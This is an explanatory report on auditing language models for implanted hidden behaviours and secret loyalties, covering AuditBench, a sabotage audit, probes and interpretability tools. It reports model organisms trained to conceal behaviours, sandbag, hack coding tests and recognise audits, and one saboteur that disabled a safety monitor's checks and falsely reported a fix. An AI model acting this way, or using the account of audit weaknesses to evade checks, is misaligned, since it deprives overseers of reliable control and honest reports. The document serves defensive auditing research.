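Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench* so that their results would not depend on a single one. All started as Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and were trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are obvious in almost any conversation, such as flattering the user or promoting itself. Others are much closer to backdoors and hidden loyalties. One set of models subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. A third inserts encoded messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when its task appears to be writing training data for other models.

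Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four models. Two learned it from example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and two from documents that described PRISM-4 as behaving that way. The team reports that the models trained on documents confessed to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. Because a model that confesses is too easy to audit, the team then trained all the models not to confess. Half learned from examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other half received stronger training that also penalised confessions, which cut their confession rates to 1% or 2%.

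The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under audit and write that model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. Once it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if another model judged any of the ten guesses to be right, which is a fairly generous standard. The team ran 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 attempts in all.

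The most successful tools got the model to write something other than an ordinary assistant answer. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text without a chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The training against confession taught the models what to withhold when they answer as an assistant, and these tools can get around it.

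The team tested each of the three tools in two forms. In the plain form, the auditor wrote every input itself. In the assisted form, a helper model wrote a varied batch of inputs, ran them all, and gave the auditor the results.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
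| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling gave the most encouraging result for finding triggers. With ordinary chat, the auditor rarely discovered that a model praised Anthropic researchers, because it had no reason to claim to be one. When the helper had such a model write users' messages, the model revealed the trigger by writing messages in which users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The auditor then tried that introduction itself, compared the answers with those other users got, and saw the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. Both models had received the weaker training against confession.

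An outside auditor may not be able to use all of these tools. Petri now leaves prefilling off by default because many leading models no longer allow it. Text completion and user sampling both require control over the raw input format, which a company doesn't have to give its customers.

White-box tools were less effective than the best black-box tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models given the stronger training.

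How the team trained a model affected the auditor's success at least as much as the auditor's tools did. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and only weakly trained not to confess, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and strongly trained not to confess. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest type, but on the hardest type no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which type most resembles a flaw in a future leading model. For deliberately implanted flaws, 22% is the safer figure to plan around, because an attacker who wants a loyalty to last will not choose the type that is easiest to find.

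### Why a useful tool can make an auditor worse

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an auditor, by checking whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test barely raised the auditor's success rate or even lowered it, a discrepancy the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

The auditor never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the attempts in which it was available. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing. A helper model made such a difference because it used the available tool many times, with varied inputs, whether or not the auditor would have thought to.

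A tool can also distract the auditor. When the auditor had the results of earlier Petri audits, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those attempts it spent questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. It became better at spotting models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17) and worse at spotting models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). These results don't fairly measure Petri as a whole, because the team used its built-in seeds, which mostly present opportunities for sabotage. Steering models towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the auditor then investigated.

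The auditor can see good evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. Some of the 56 models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. One white-box tool gave the auditor a strong hint by showing that such a model was representing the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. Other models become steadily more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this escalation plainly, but the auditor attributed it to flattery.

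A stronger auditor would probably avoid some of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But the benchmark's models may be easier to catch than a model with a real implant, for two reasons. First, the team added each behaviour through a short period of narrow extra training, which is known to leave traces that a flaw acquired more gradually might not. Second, AuditBench's main comparison includes no clean models, and the auditor knew that every model had something planted in it and only had to identify what it was. The scores therefore don't measure how often the auditor would accuse a clean model.

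### Three saboteurs and two benign models

In a smaller test at Anthropic that included clean models, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company and prepared two benign versions for comparison. They then ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. The company's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

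He classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and said he would try hard to block a broad release. He put it below 50% for the benign models, though he saw some warning signs he would have followed up in a real audit. The evidence against the saboteurs was sometimes blatant. In one transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled the monitor's lists of warning signs, so the monitor would no longer detect deception or attempts to avoid shutdown, and reported that the problem was fixed.

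Without Bowman, the auditing agent would have exposed only one of the three models trained to sabotage. The agent clearly singled out the one trained on the most destructive examples in its scores and summary. It had also flagged individual incriminating transcripts from the other two, but it lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. All five models, including the benign ones, behaved somewhat erratically, which raised their average scores. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had marked as bizarre. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent's averages would have been enough if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

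This weakness should be fairly easy to fix, since the agent found the evidence and only failed to report it. Until someone fixes it, a developer should read an agent's worst transcripts as well as its summary, because a backdoor that appears in three out of two thousand conversations will hardly change an average.

"Overt" means that the researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide from an audit. Two of them were trained on examples written by a model that had been told to be subtle, but they still sometimes committed unmistakable sabotage. If a model only ever did slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes, no single transcript would be strong evidence of sabotage. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do this effectively.

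They also did not test a model that recognises an audit and behaves well until it ends, or one that has learned not to admit its aims. The agent obtained some confessions by prefilling answers and by reading the models' private reasoning, where one model referred to its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Those methods might fail on a model with different training. The saboteurs also sometimes misbehaved on programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them than a backdoor confined to Anthropic-related tasks would.

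The test also covered only five models, so random guessing would get them all right one time in 32. An auditor that wrongly accused half of all clean models would still clear both clean models in this test one time in four. The test is good evidence that Anthropic's process can catch a model that sabotages clumsily, but two clean models are too few to establish a false positive rate.

### Auditing in late 2026

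The leading companies now routinely use auditing agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of its three approaches, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and deployment. Anthropic has cautioned that evaluations like Petri are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

Outsiders have started to check the companies' methods. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and study how well its internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward gaming.

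Investigators also use AI to find out what other AI systems have done. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the transcripts, but its team was still unsure whether the models' account was accurate. METR could not settle this by checking everything itself, because no human team could have read all the transcripts in time.

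### How to read a pass

A developer whose model passes an audit wants to know how likely the model is to be compromised anyway. That likelihood depends on the auditor's success rate, how often the auditor accuses clean models, and how common compromised models are.

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is compromised, and the auditor flags 80% of compromised models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are compromised, and the auditor flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. About 1.6% of the flagged models (80 of 5,075) are therefore compromised, compared with about 0.02% of the models that pass (20 of 94,925).

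So a flag from a fairly good auditor is almost certainly a false alarm. A model that passes is very unlikely to be compromised, but mostly because the chance was only 0.1% before the audit. The pass cut it to about a fifth of that. A developer with specific reasons for suspicion, such as signs that someone tampered with the training data, starts from a much higher figure. The table shows what happens if that figure is 1 in 10, and if the auditor catches only 22% of compromised models, as in AuditBench's hardest group. The 22% is only a rough guide, because naming a behaviour is a different task from flagging a model. The false positive rate is 5% throughout.

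| Compromised before the audit | Detection rate | Chance that a flagged model is compromised | Chance that a passed model is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 33% | 8.4% |

In the last row, passing the audit lowers the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is compromised only from 10% to 8.4%.

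Flags are the easier result to improve on, because a developer can audit the flagged models again. If a second audit has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first audit's, it will flag 64 of the 80 compromised models and about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones. In that case, about 20% of the models flagged by both audits are compromised. Better still, a person can read the transcripts behind each flag, as Bowman did.

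Repeating the audit helps less with a model that passed, because the auditor may miss the same kinds of implant each time. If the misses were independent, a second audit would catch 16 of the 20 compromised models that got through. But an 80% detection rate may mean that the auditor nearly always finds four kinds of implant and never finds a fifth. The 20 models would then all have the fifth kind, and further audits would miss them too. The AuditBench results look somewhat like this, since the same auditor reliably spots flattery but often misses behaviours that depend on context.

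## Can an auditor find a secret loyalty by questioning the model?

Auditing agents tend to miss context-dependent behaviour such as a narrow secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger provide the most direct test of whether questioning can expose one. Their models encourage a user towards extreme acts only if the user holds extreme views that would benefit one politician. Auditors never found the loyalty when they did not know the politician's name, and found it only occasionally when they did.

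### What the auditors knew

Lamerton and Roger built the loyalty into the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion-weight versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available Chinese models. They first checked that the models showed the loyalty. In 200 test conversations that met the conditions, each model did so about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user's views did not meet the condition, and at most 1% when the user supported a different politician. An auditor who recreated the right situation would therefore have about a 97% chance of seeing the loyalty within three conversations (1 − 0.3³).

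The audits covered five levels of prior knowledge. At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly whom it serves, when and how
- prefilling its answer so that it seemed about to admit something
- prefilling a supposedly private scratchpad
- using text completion on a sentence about the assistant's loyalty
- opening a conversation and letting the model write both sides, so that it questioned itself

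Each technique had ten prompts, each run three times. Across all techniques, this gave 150 answers per model at every level. The table shows the share of those answers that revealed the loyalty.

| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
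| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | All of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

At level 4, single techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time. The best result came from simply asking the 7-billion-weight model, and the scratchpad did not work on any model. A vague admission of some hidden objective did not count as a success, because models often invent one when an auditor presses them. Untrained versions of the same models produced no confirmed revelations at any level, so the few successes are probably genuine.

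Lamerton and Roger reported in an earlier write-up that direct questioning never worked, and Kwon and colleagues say the same in the summary of their research agenda. The earlier run collected ten answers per technique, while the later one collected 30. If a technique gets the model to reveal its loyalty 10% of the time, ten answers will contain no revelation about 35% of the time, so a small audit can easily miss a technique that works.

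Level 3 is the most surprising failure, since the auditor knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. But that user also had to support a particular politician, and the auditor did not know which one. Most of the prompts also asked the model about its loyalty instead of putting it in a situation where it would act on one. The model may also have had little to admit. *Did you lie?* (2026), which surveys the model organisms used in research on lie detection and auditing, notes that it is hard to rule out that some of them have learned which inputs call for which outputs without representing anything like a secret. If that is true of these models, their failure to reveal a loyalty when questioned is weak evidence about how well a model that understands whom it serves would keep the secret.

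### An untrained model that looked loyal

Petri can recreate the situation as well as ask the model about it, but this made no difference at levels 1 to 3. The researchers read the transcripts and found no case of the loyalty. Petri's four relevant scores, one of which measures help with terrorism, were about as high for models that hadn't been trained to be loyal as for those that had.

At level 5, the researchers instructed Petri to play angry, disillusioned supporters of the politician who were ready for extreme action. They saw the loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of audits of the middle one. They also saw it in 70% of audits of a version of the smallest model without the loyalty training. An auditor judging by these rates would have suspected that clean model more than any of the three loyal ones.

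The reason is that the loyal behaviour is helping a user with something harmful, and a weak model often does that without any loyalty. Petri's user always wanted to help the same politician, so any harmful help looked like loyalty to that politician. The loyal models had also learned to refuse in situations that almost met the condition, which may have made them more cautious than their untrained versions. The figures are also rough because each model had only 20 audits. The 40% could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, and the 70% from about 48% to 85%.

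The problem seems to shrink as models improve. Lamerton and Roger found it hard to tell loyalty from general willingness to help extremists in the two smaller models' transcripts, but the largest model's harmful answers were more clearly tied to the politician.

### The same loyalty in the training data

A second model found the loyalty much more easily by reading the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary chat logs at three concentrations and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each mixture. They asked it only to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each conversation was as training data. When 12.5% of the mixture was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned, a precision of 71%. Precision was 60% (three of five) at 6.25% and 33% (one of three) at 3.125%.

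Precision seems to have fallen because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, not because the monitor became less accurate. In each of the three samples, it gave the top rating to exactly two harmless conversations, about 2% of the harmless ones. The samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in total, and the monitor gave nine of them, roughly 40%, the top rating.

Questioning almost never exposed the loyalty in models trained on these mixtures. The models showed it in 56% to 65% of the test conversations that met the conditions, but when the auditor knew the principal, the fixed techniques revealed it in only two of 450 answers.

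A real attacker would probably poison a much smaller share of the data. If 250 poisoned conversations were hidden among a million and the monitor kept the same error rates, it would give the top rating to about 100 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones. A person reading these in random order would need to read about 200 to find a poisoned one, which would take a few hours. One would be enough to start an investigation, because there is no innocent reason to train a model to give operational advice on political violence. This works only because the examples are so blatant, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write subtler ones.

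### Testing one name at a time

An outside auditor rarely has the training data, so they usually have to question the model. They can narrow the search by starting with a list of people and states the model might serve. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that because a secret loyalty has a specific principal, it gives defenders a "tractable defensive foothold" that accidental misalignment does not. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates and another 500 to 2,000 lower-priority insiders, which suggests how long the list would be.

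Kwon and colleagues propose testing the model in situations where the interests of a prioritised set of principals are at stake, and comparing the results with matched controls. The simplest control is the same scenario with only the principal's name changed. Like the untrained models in the Petri audits, this control shows how often the behaviour occurs without loyalty to the suspected principal.

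Suppose an auditor suspects that a company's model is loyal to the company's chief executive. The auditor writes a scenario in which a board asks the model whether a named executive should have sole power to approve changes to training data. The auditor runs it 100 times with the chief executive's name and 100 times with the name of each of four other executives of similar rank and fame. A trusted model then reads the answers with the names blacked out and records which ones support the proposal.

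Suppose the model supports the proposal 34% of the time for the chief executive and 11% of the time, on average, for the four controls. The difference is 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor then reverses the proposal, so that the board is asking whether to take away a power the executive already has. A model that tends to agree with any proposal about this person would support the removal more often than it does for the controls, while a loyal model would support it less often.

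Even a model that favours the executive in both versions may not have a secret loyalty. Its training data may have included flattering coverage of the executive, or it may have accidentally learned to defer to its developer's boss, as Grok 4 apparently did. The test can show that a model treats one person differently, but the auditor needs other evidence, such as the training data, to show that somebody intended this.

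Detecting a subtle loyalty takes far more runs. If the model supported the proposal 14% of the time for the chief executive and 11% for one control, the auditor would need about 1,900 runs per name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the loyalty activates only in a different situation, the model will treat all five executives alike no matter how many times the auditor runs the scenario.

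### Name swaps in practice

Lamerton and Roger tried a name swap on their 7-billion-weight model, using the fixed techniques at level 5. The model revealed the loyalty in 9 of 50 answers (18%) for its real principal, and in 4% to 8% for each of four other politicians. A difference of nine answers to four could easily be chance, but the real principal's lead over all four alternatives is more persuasive. Petri, also at level 5, separated the real principal from the others on three of its four scores.

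*A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes a less formal trial from a hackathon in July 2026. The organisers supplied a 7-billion-parameter model that had a hidden loyalty to a company. The model denied having a loyalty every time the entrant asked directly. In business and legal scenarios that were identical except for the company's name, it recommended strict scrutiny for the control company, but excused the market dominance of the company it was loyal to and suggested ways to improve that company's public image. The report gives no counts, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how reliable the method is.

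The choice of control names matters too. Lamerton and Roger made a less selective version of their 7-billion-weight model, which sometimes showed the loyalty towards politicians who resembled its principal. It did so in nine of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who used only the first politician as a control might have seen little difference from the principal and cleared the model. Controls should therefore include people who closely resemble the principal, to rule out fame or office as the explanation, and people who resemble the principal less, in case the loyalty extends to a whole type of person.

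Testing every combination of principal and activation condition soon takes a great many audits. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 Petri audits for each combination, so 25 names and 20 plausible conditions would require 10,000 audits. Adding 2,000 insiders would raise the total to 810,000. They call a brute-force search prohibitive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. That seems too pessimistic for a leading AI company testing only the 25 names, but about right once the insiders are included. The candidates can act as controls for one another, which saves some work.

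A long list also produces more false positives. If each test wrongly flagged a principal 5% of the time, a clean model would appear loyal to one or two principals on a list of 25 and to about 100 on a list of 2,000. The auditor can rule out most of these by repeating the test with new scenarios.

### How much a name is worth

Level 4 comes closest to this plan, because the auditor has a name and must guess the rest. Only 3% to 6% of answers revealed the loyalty, but an auditor needs only a few that do. By that measure, learning the name made a hopeless search feasible, since at 5% per answer, 150 answers are almost certain to include at least one that reveals the loyalty (1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰ is over 99.9%).

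It is hard to know which answers to believe. The people who checked the successes already knew which loyalty they were looking for. The model that first judged the answers also had a full description of the loyalty, yet about a third of the answers it flagged were false positives. An auditor with only a name would have no such description to check apparent confessions against. A name swap is one possible check. When Lamerton and Roger tried one with Petri at level 4, the real principal stood out from the alternatives only when the auditor also knew the activation condition.

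The auditor therefore needs a list of situations as well as a list of names. The auditor can guess some of these situations from what a principal would want. A chief executive planning to seize control of a company might want help with weakening oversight, silencing critics and influencing the next model, while a foreign state might care more about sanctions, military planning and access to secrets. This approach should work fairly well on a model that acts on such interests at every opportunity, but a model that does so only when given a password or an unusual type of user could pass every test that includes its principal's name.

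### Models that recognise the test

Test recognition is a particular problem with loyalties that activate only when nobody seems to be testing the model. One activation condition in Lamerton and Roger's level 3 instructions was evidence that the scenario was real and not a researcher probing the model. An auditor who asks a model about its secret loyalties gives it strong evidence that it is being probed.

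Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a simpler version of the same problem. They trained five models with 8 billion weights to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning and another left out obvious risks. They tried ten prompting attacks, five that used prefilling and five that had the model play a character other than an assistant, and collected 100 answers per attack from each model. The hidden behaviour appeared about as often in clean control models as in the trained ones. In this test, the system prompt indicated whether anyone would review the answers, but a more capable model might infer this from clues in the scenario.

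For any worrying transcript, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit. The second question applies just as much to a reassuring transcript.

Name swaps don't remove this problem. If the model recognises the chief executive scenario as a loyalty test and answers neutrally whichever name is used, the difference between the names disappears. If it recognises the test in 80% of runs and behaves normally in the rest, the 23-point difference would shrink to under five points, and the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many runs to measure it with the same relative precision. Unusual scenarios that name a powerful person are probably among the easiest to recognise as tests.

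An auditor can exploit a model's ability to recognise tests by running a scenario in two versions, one plainly a test and the other buried in an ordinary task, such as summarising a long set of board papers. Favouring the chief executive only in the second version is more suspicious than doing so in both, because a bias the model shows even in an obvious test is more likely to be accidental. The comparison depends on the second version being convincing, and auditing agents still find it difficult to produce convincing scenarios.

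### From small models to frontier ones

Lamerton and Roger's models are all small compared with those of the leading companies, and some of their results may not apply to much larger models. The confusion with untrained models is the most likely to fade, because frontier models refuse most requests for help with political violence, so one that helps only a single politician's supporters will be much easier to distinguish.

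It is less clear whether larger models would be better at keeping the secret. At level 5, the fixed techniques revealed the loyalty in 16.7% of the largest model's answers and 4.7% of the smallest's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Lamerton and Roger suggest that greater capability may make a loyalty harder to hide. A frontier model might have more knowledge of its own loyalty for questioning to reveal, but it would also be better at recognising an audit and choosing what to leave out. The results cover only three models from one family, so they cannot show which effect would be stronger.

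The loyalty's fragility may also partly explain the zeros at levels 1 to 3. The main models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the researchers' test conversations but in only 40% to 50% of Petri's, even when Petri was given full information. For the three models trained on diluted data, the rate fell from around 60% to 5% (three of 60 audits). So the auditor probably sometimes created the right situation, but the loyalty failed to activate. A well-resourced attacker could make the loyalty more reliable, which would make it more dangerous in use but also easier to trigger in an audit.

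The same doubt applies to other test models. Before running their own experiments on the AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues kept only those whose hidden behaviour was clearly different from the original model's. Seven models qualified, but the one that favours Russia did not. When an auditor misses a loyalty that faint, the reason may be that it was weakly implanted, as much as any failing in the auditor.

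The biggest limitation of this evidence is that these implants are simpler than the loyalties that worry researchers most. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* stresses that subtly favouring someone is very different from reasoning strategically on that person's behalf. Lamerton and Roger's models always did roughly the same thing when activated, so an auditor who knew the activation condition could look for one kind of answer. A strategic model could help its principal in a different way each time, and could decide that doing nothing during an audit would help most.

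## What does access to a model's internals add?

A model can leave a hidden loyalty out of its answers, but anyone with a copy of its weights can record the computation that produces them. If the model internally represents a politician it is loyal to, or the fact that it is being tested, the recording may show this even when the answers don't.

The recording consists of activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and updates these lists through a series of layers. It uses the final list to choose the next token. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token, so a 1,000-token conversation produces about 131 million numbers. Nobody can read these directly, but an auditor can test them for one chosen property with a probe, split them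 into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder, or train another model to describe them in words.

### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, the auditor collects two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as dishonest and honest answers, runs the model on them, and records the activations at one layer. In the simplest version, the auditor averages the activations for each set and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction, w, in the space of possible activations. To score a new activation h, the auditor computes w · h by multiplying the corresponding numbers in w and h and adding up the products. A high score means that h lies towards the first set, and the auditor chooses a score above which to raise an alarm.

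In 2024 Anthropic researchers tried this on the sleeper agents. They built directions from general questions that contained no trigger, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes still detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means a probe gives a randomly chosen misbehaving case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time.

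That is a remarkable result for such a simple tool, but it doesn't solve the auditor's problem. The probe responds when the model is about to misbehave, which a backdoored model does only when the trigger is present. An auditor who runs the probe on 10,000 ordinary prompts will see only normal scores. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a defender has prompts that activate the backdoor (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

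A probe is better suited to watching a model in use, because then the attacker has to supply the trigger. It also takes little enough compute to run on every answer. If a company's model gives 10 million answers a day and the probe wrongly flags one in a thousand, there will be 10,000 false alarms a day, which is too many for people to read but not for a trusted model. It is uncertain how well a probe would work on a real implant. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that another model family, or a backdoor built with a known probe in mind, may not produce the same signal.

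### Pushing along a direction

If a direction in a model's activations shows that the model is about to misbehave, shifting the activations the other way might stop it. This is called steering. While the model runs, the user replaces its activations h with h + αw, where w is the direction and α sets how large the shift is.

In *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Their intended users were people who download altered models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. More than 9,000 models there have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. That removal changes a model's weights, so a user can't tell just from a difference between its files and the original's whether someone also added a backdoor.

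Steering along a probe direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knows the trigger has already found the backdoor. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

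Detection and steering are different tests, so this doesn't refute the 2024 probes. A probe can detect misbehaviour using a direction that plays no part in causing it, and steering along that direction wouldn't stop the misbehaviour.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights to continue English text in French or German after a trigger. They found directions that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these directions did not necessarily control the switch of language. Removing other directions did suppress it. Steering along a single direction can also have unpredictable effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built one that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. *Ghost Hunt* is therefore good evidence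 that a general-purpose direction won't disarm an unknown backdoor, but it is hardly any evidence about whether a probe would detect one being triggered.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to list whatever is present. It is a small neural network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

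h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes the sum to match the original activation while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Because so few features are active at a time, each one is more likely to represent something recognisable, such as recipes or French. A person or a model finds out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which the feature is most active.

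An autoencoder's features depend on its training data, so it may have no feature for a rare concept, and implants are usually rare by design. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, avoid training an autoencoder by using the model's own neurons, the individual units inside its layers. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

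### Four teams and a secret objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in a blind auditing game that Anthropic later gave to its auditing agents. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had learned to pursue high scores in general and not just 47 specific habits. At first the model readily admitted this aim, so the researchers also trained it never to do so.

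Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After a period of open exploration, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

Two of the four teams could use sparse autoencoders and search the training data. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of papers from March 2025, the third team had the training data and could sample from the model without restrictions but could not use the autoencoders, and the fourth had only the access an ordinary customer would have.

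The three teams with training data all found the objective, and the team without it failed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. That researcher's team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until they found one for biases in reward models. The texts on which this feature was most active included the made-up documents. The team without autoencoders found the objective by prefilling the model's answer with the start of a private note about what it should not mention. The model sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models.

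When Anthropic's researchers ran an ordinary search of the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence, it found the incriminating documents just as well as the autoencoder had. They had first thought the autoencoder was extracting hidden knowledge from the model, but in this case it had worked as a complicated way to search the training data.

Examining the model's internal features worked better when the auditor started from a symptom. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, some of the features active as it wrote the recipe represented reward-model biases, and switching these features on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. Searching the data for similar text found only more recipes. An auditor who notices that a model is oddly kind to one politician could use features in the same way, to look for a reason that doesn't appear in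 the model's answers.

Even this may depend on access to the training data. In later experiments, auditing agents could win the game with an autoencoder trained on the made-up documents, but not with one trained on text that lacked them. An outside auditor would normally be limited to the second kind, because they would have a copy of the weights but not know which documents to include.

### Models that describe activations

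Anthropic's more recent approach uses a language model to describe activations in words. One such model, called an activation oracle, answers questions about activations, such as what language a text is in or whether the model being studied represents its situation as a test. To train the oracle, researchers take activations from conversations where they already know the answer, for example because a system prompt set the topic. They insert each activation into the oracle's input in place of a word and train the oracle to answer correctly.

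Nobody knows the right answers for the cases that matter most, such as what a model is concealing, so the oracle has to generalise from easier ones. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses three copies of the model being studied. The first is left unchanged, and the researchers record its activations. The second, the describer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activation from those paragraphs alone.

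Training rewards the describer for text that leads to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer. Both copies first need practice on summaries written by another model, since without it the describer produces nonsense. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

Guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The practice stage scores about 0.3 or 0.4, and the finished versions score 0.6 to 0.8.

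In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They report that, without seeing the training data, the auditor found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% when it used other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models.

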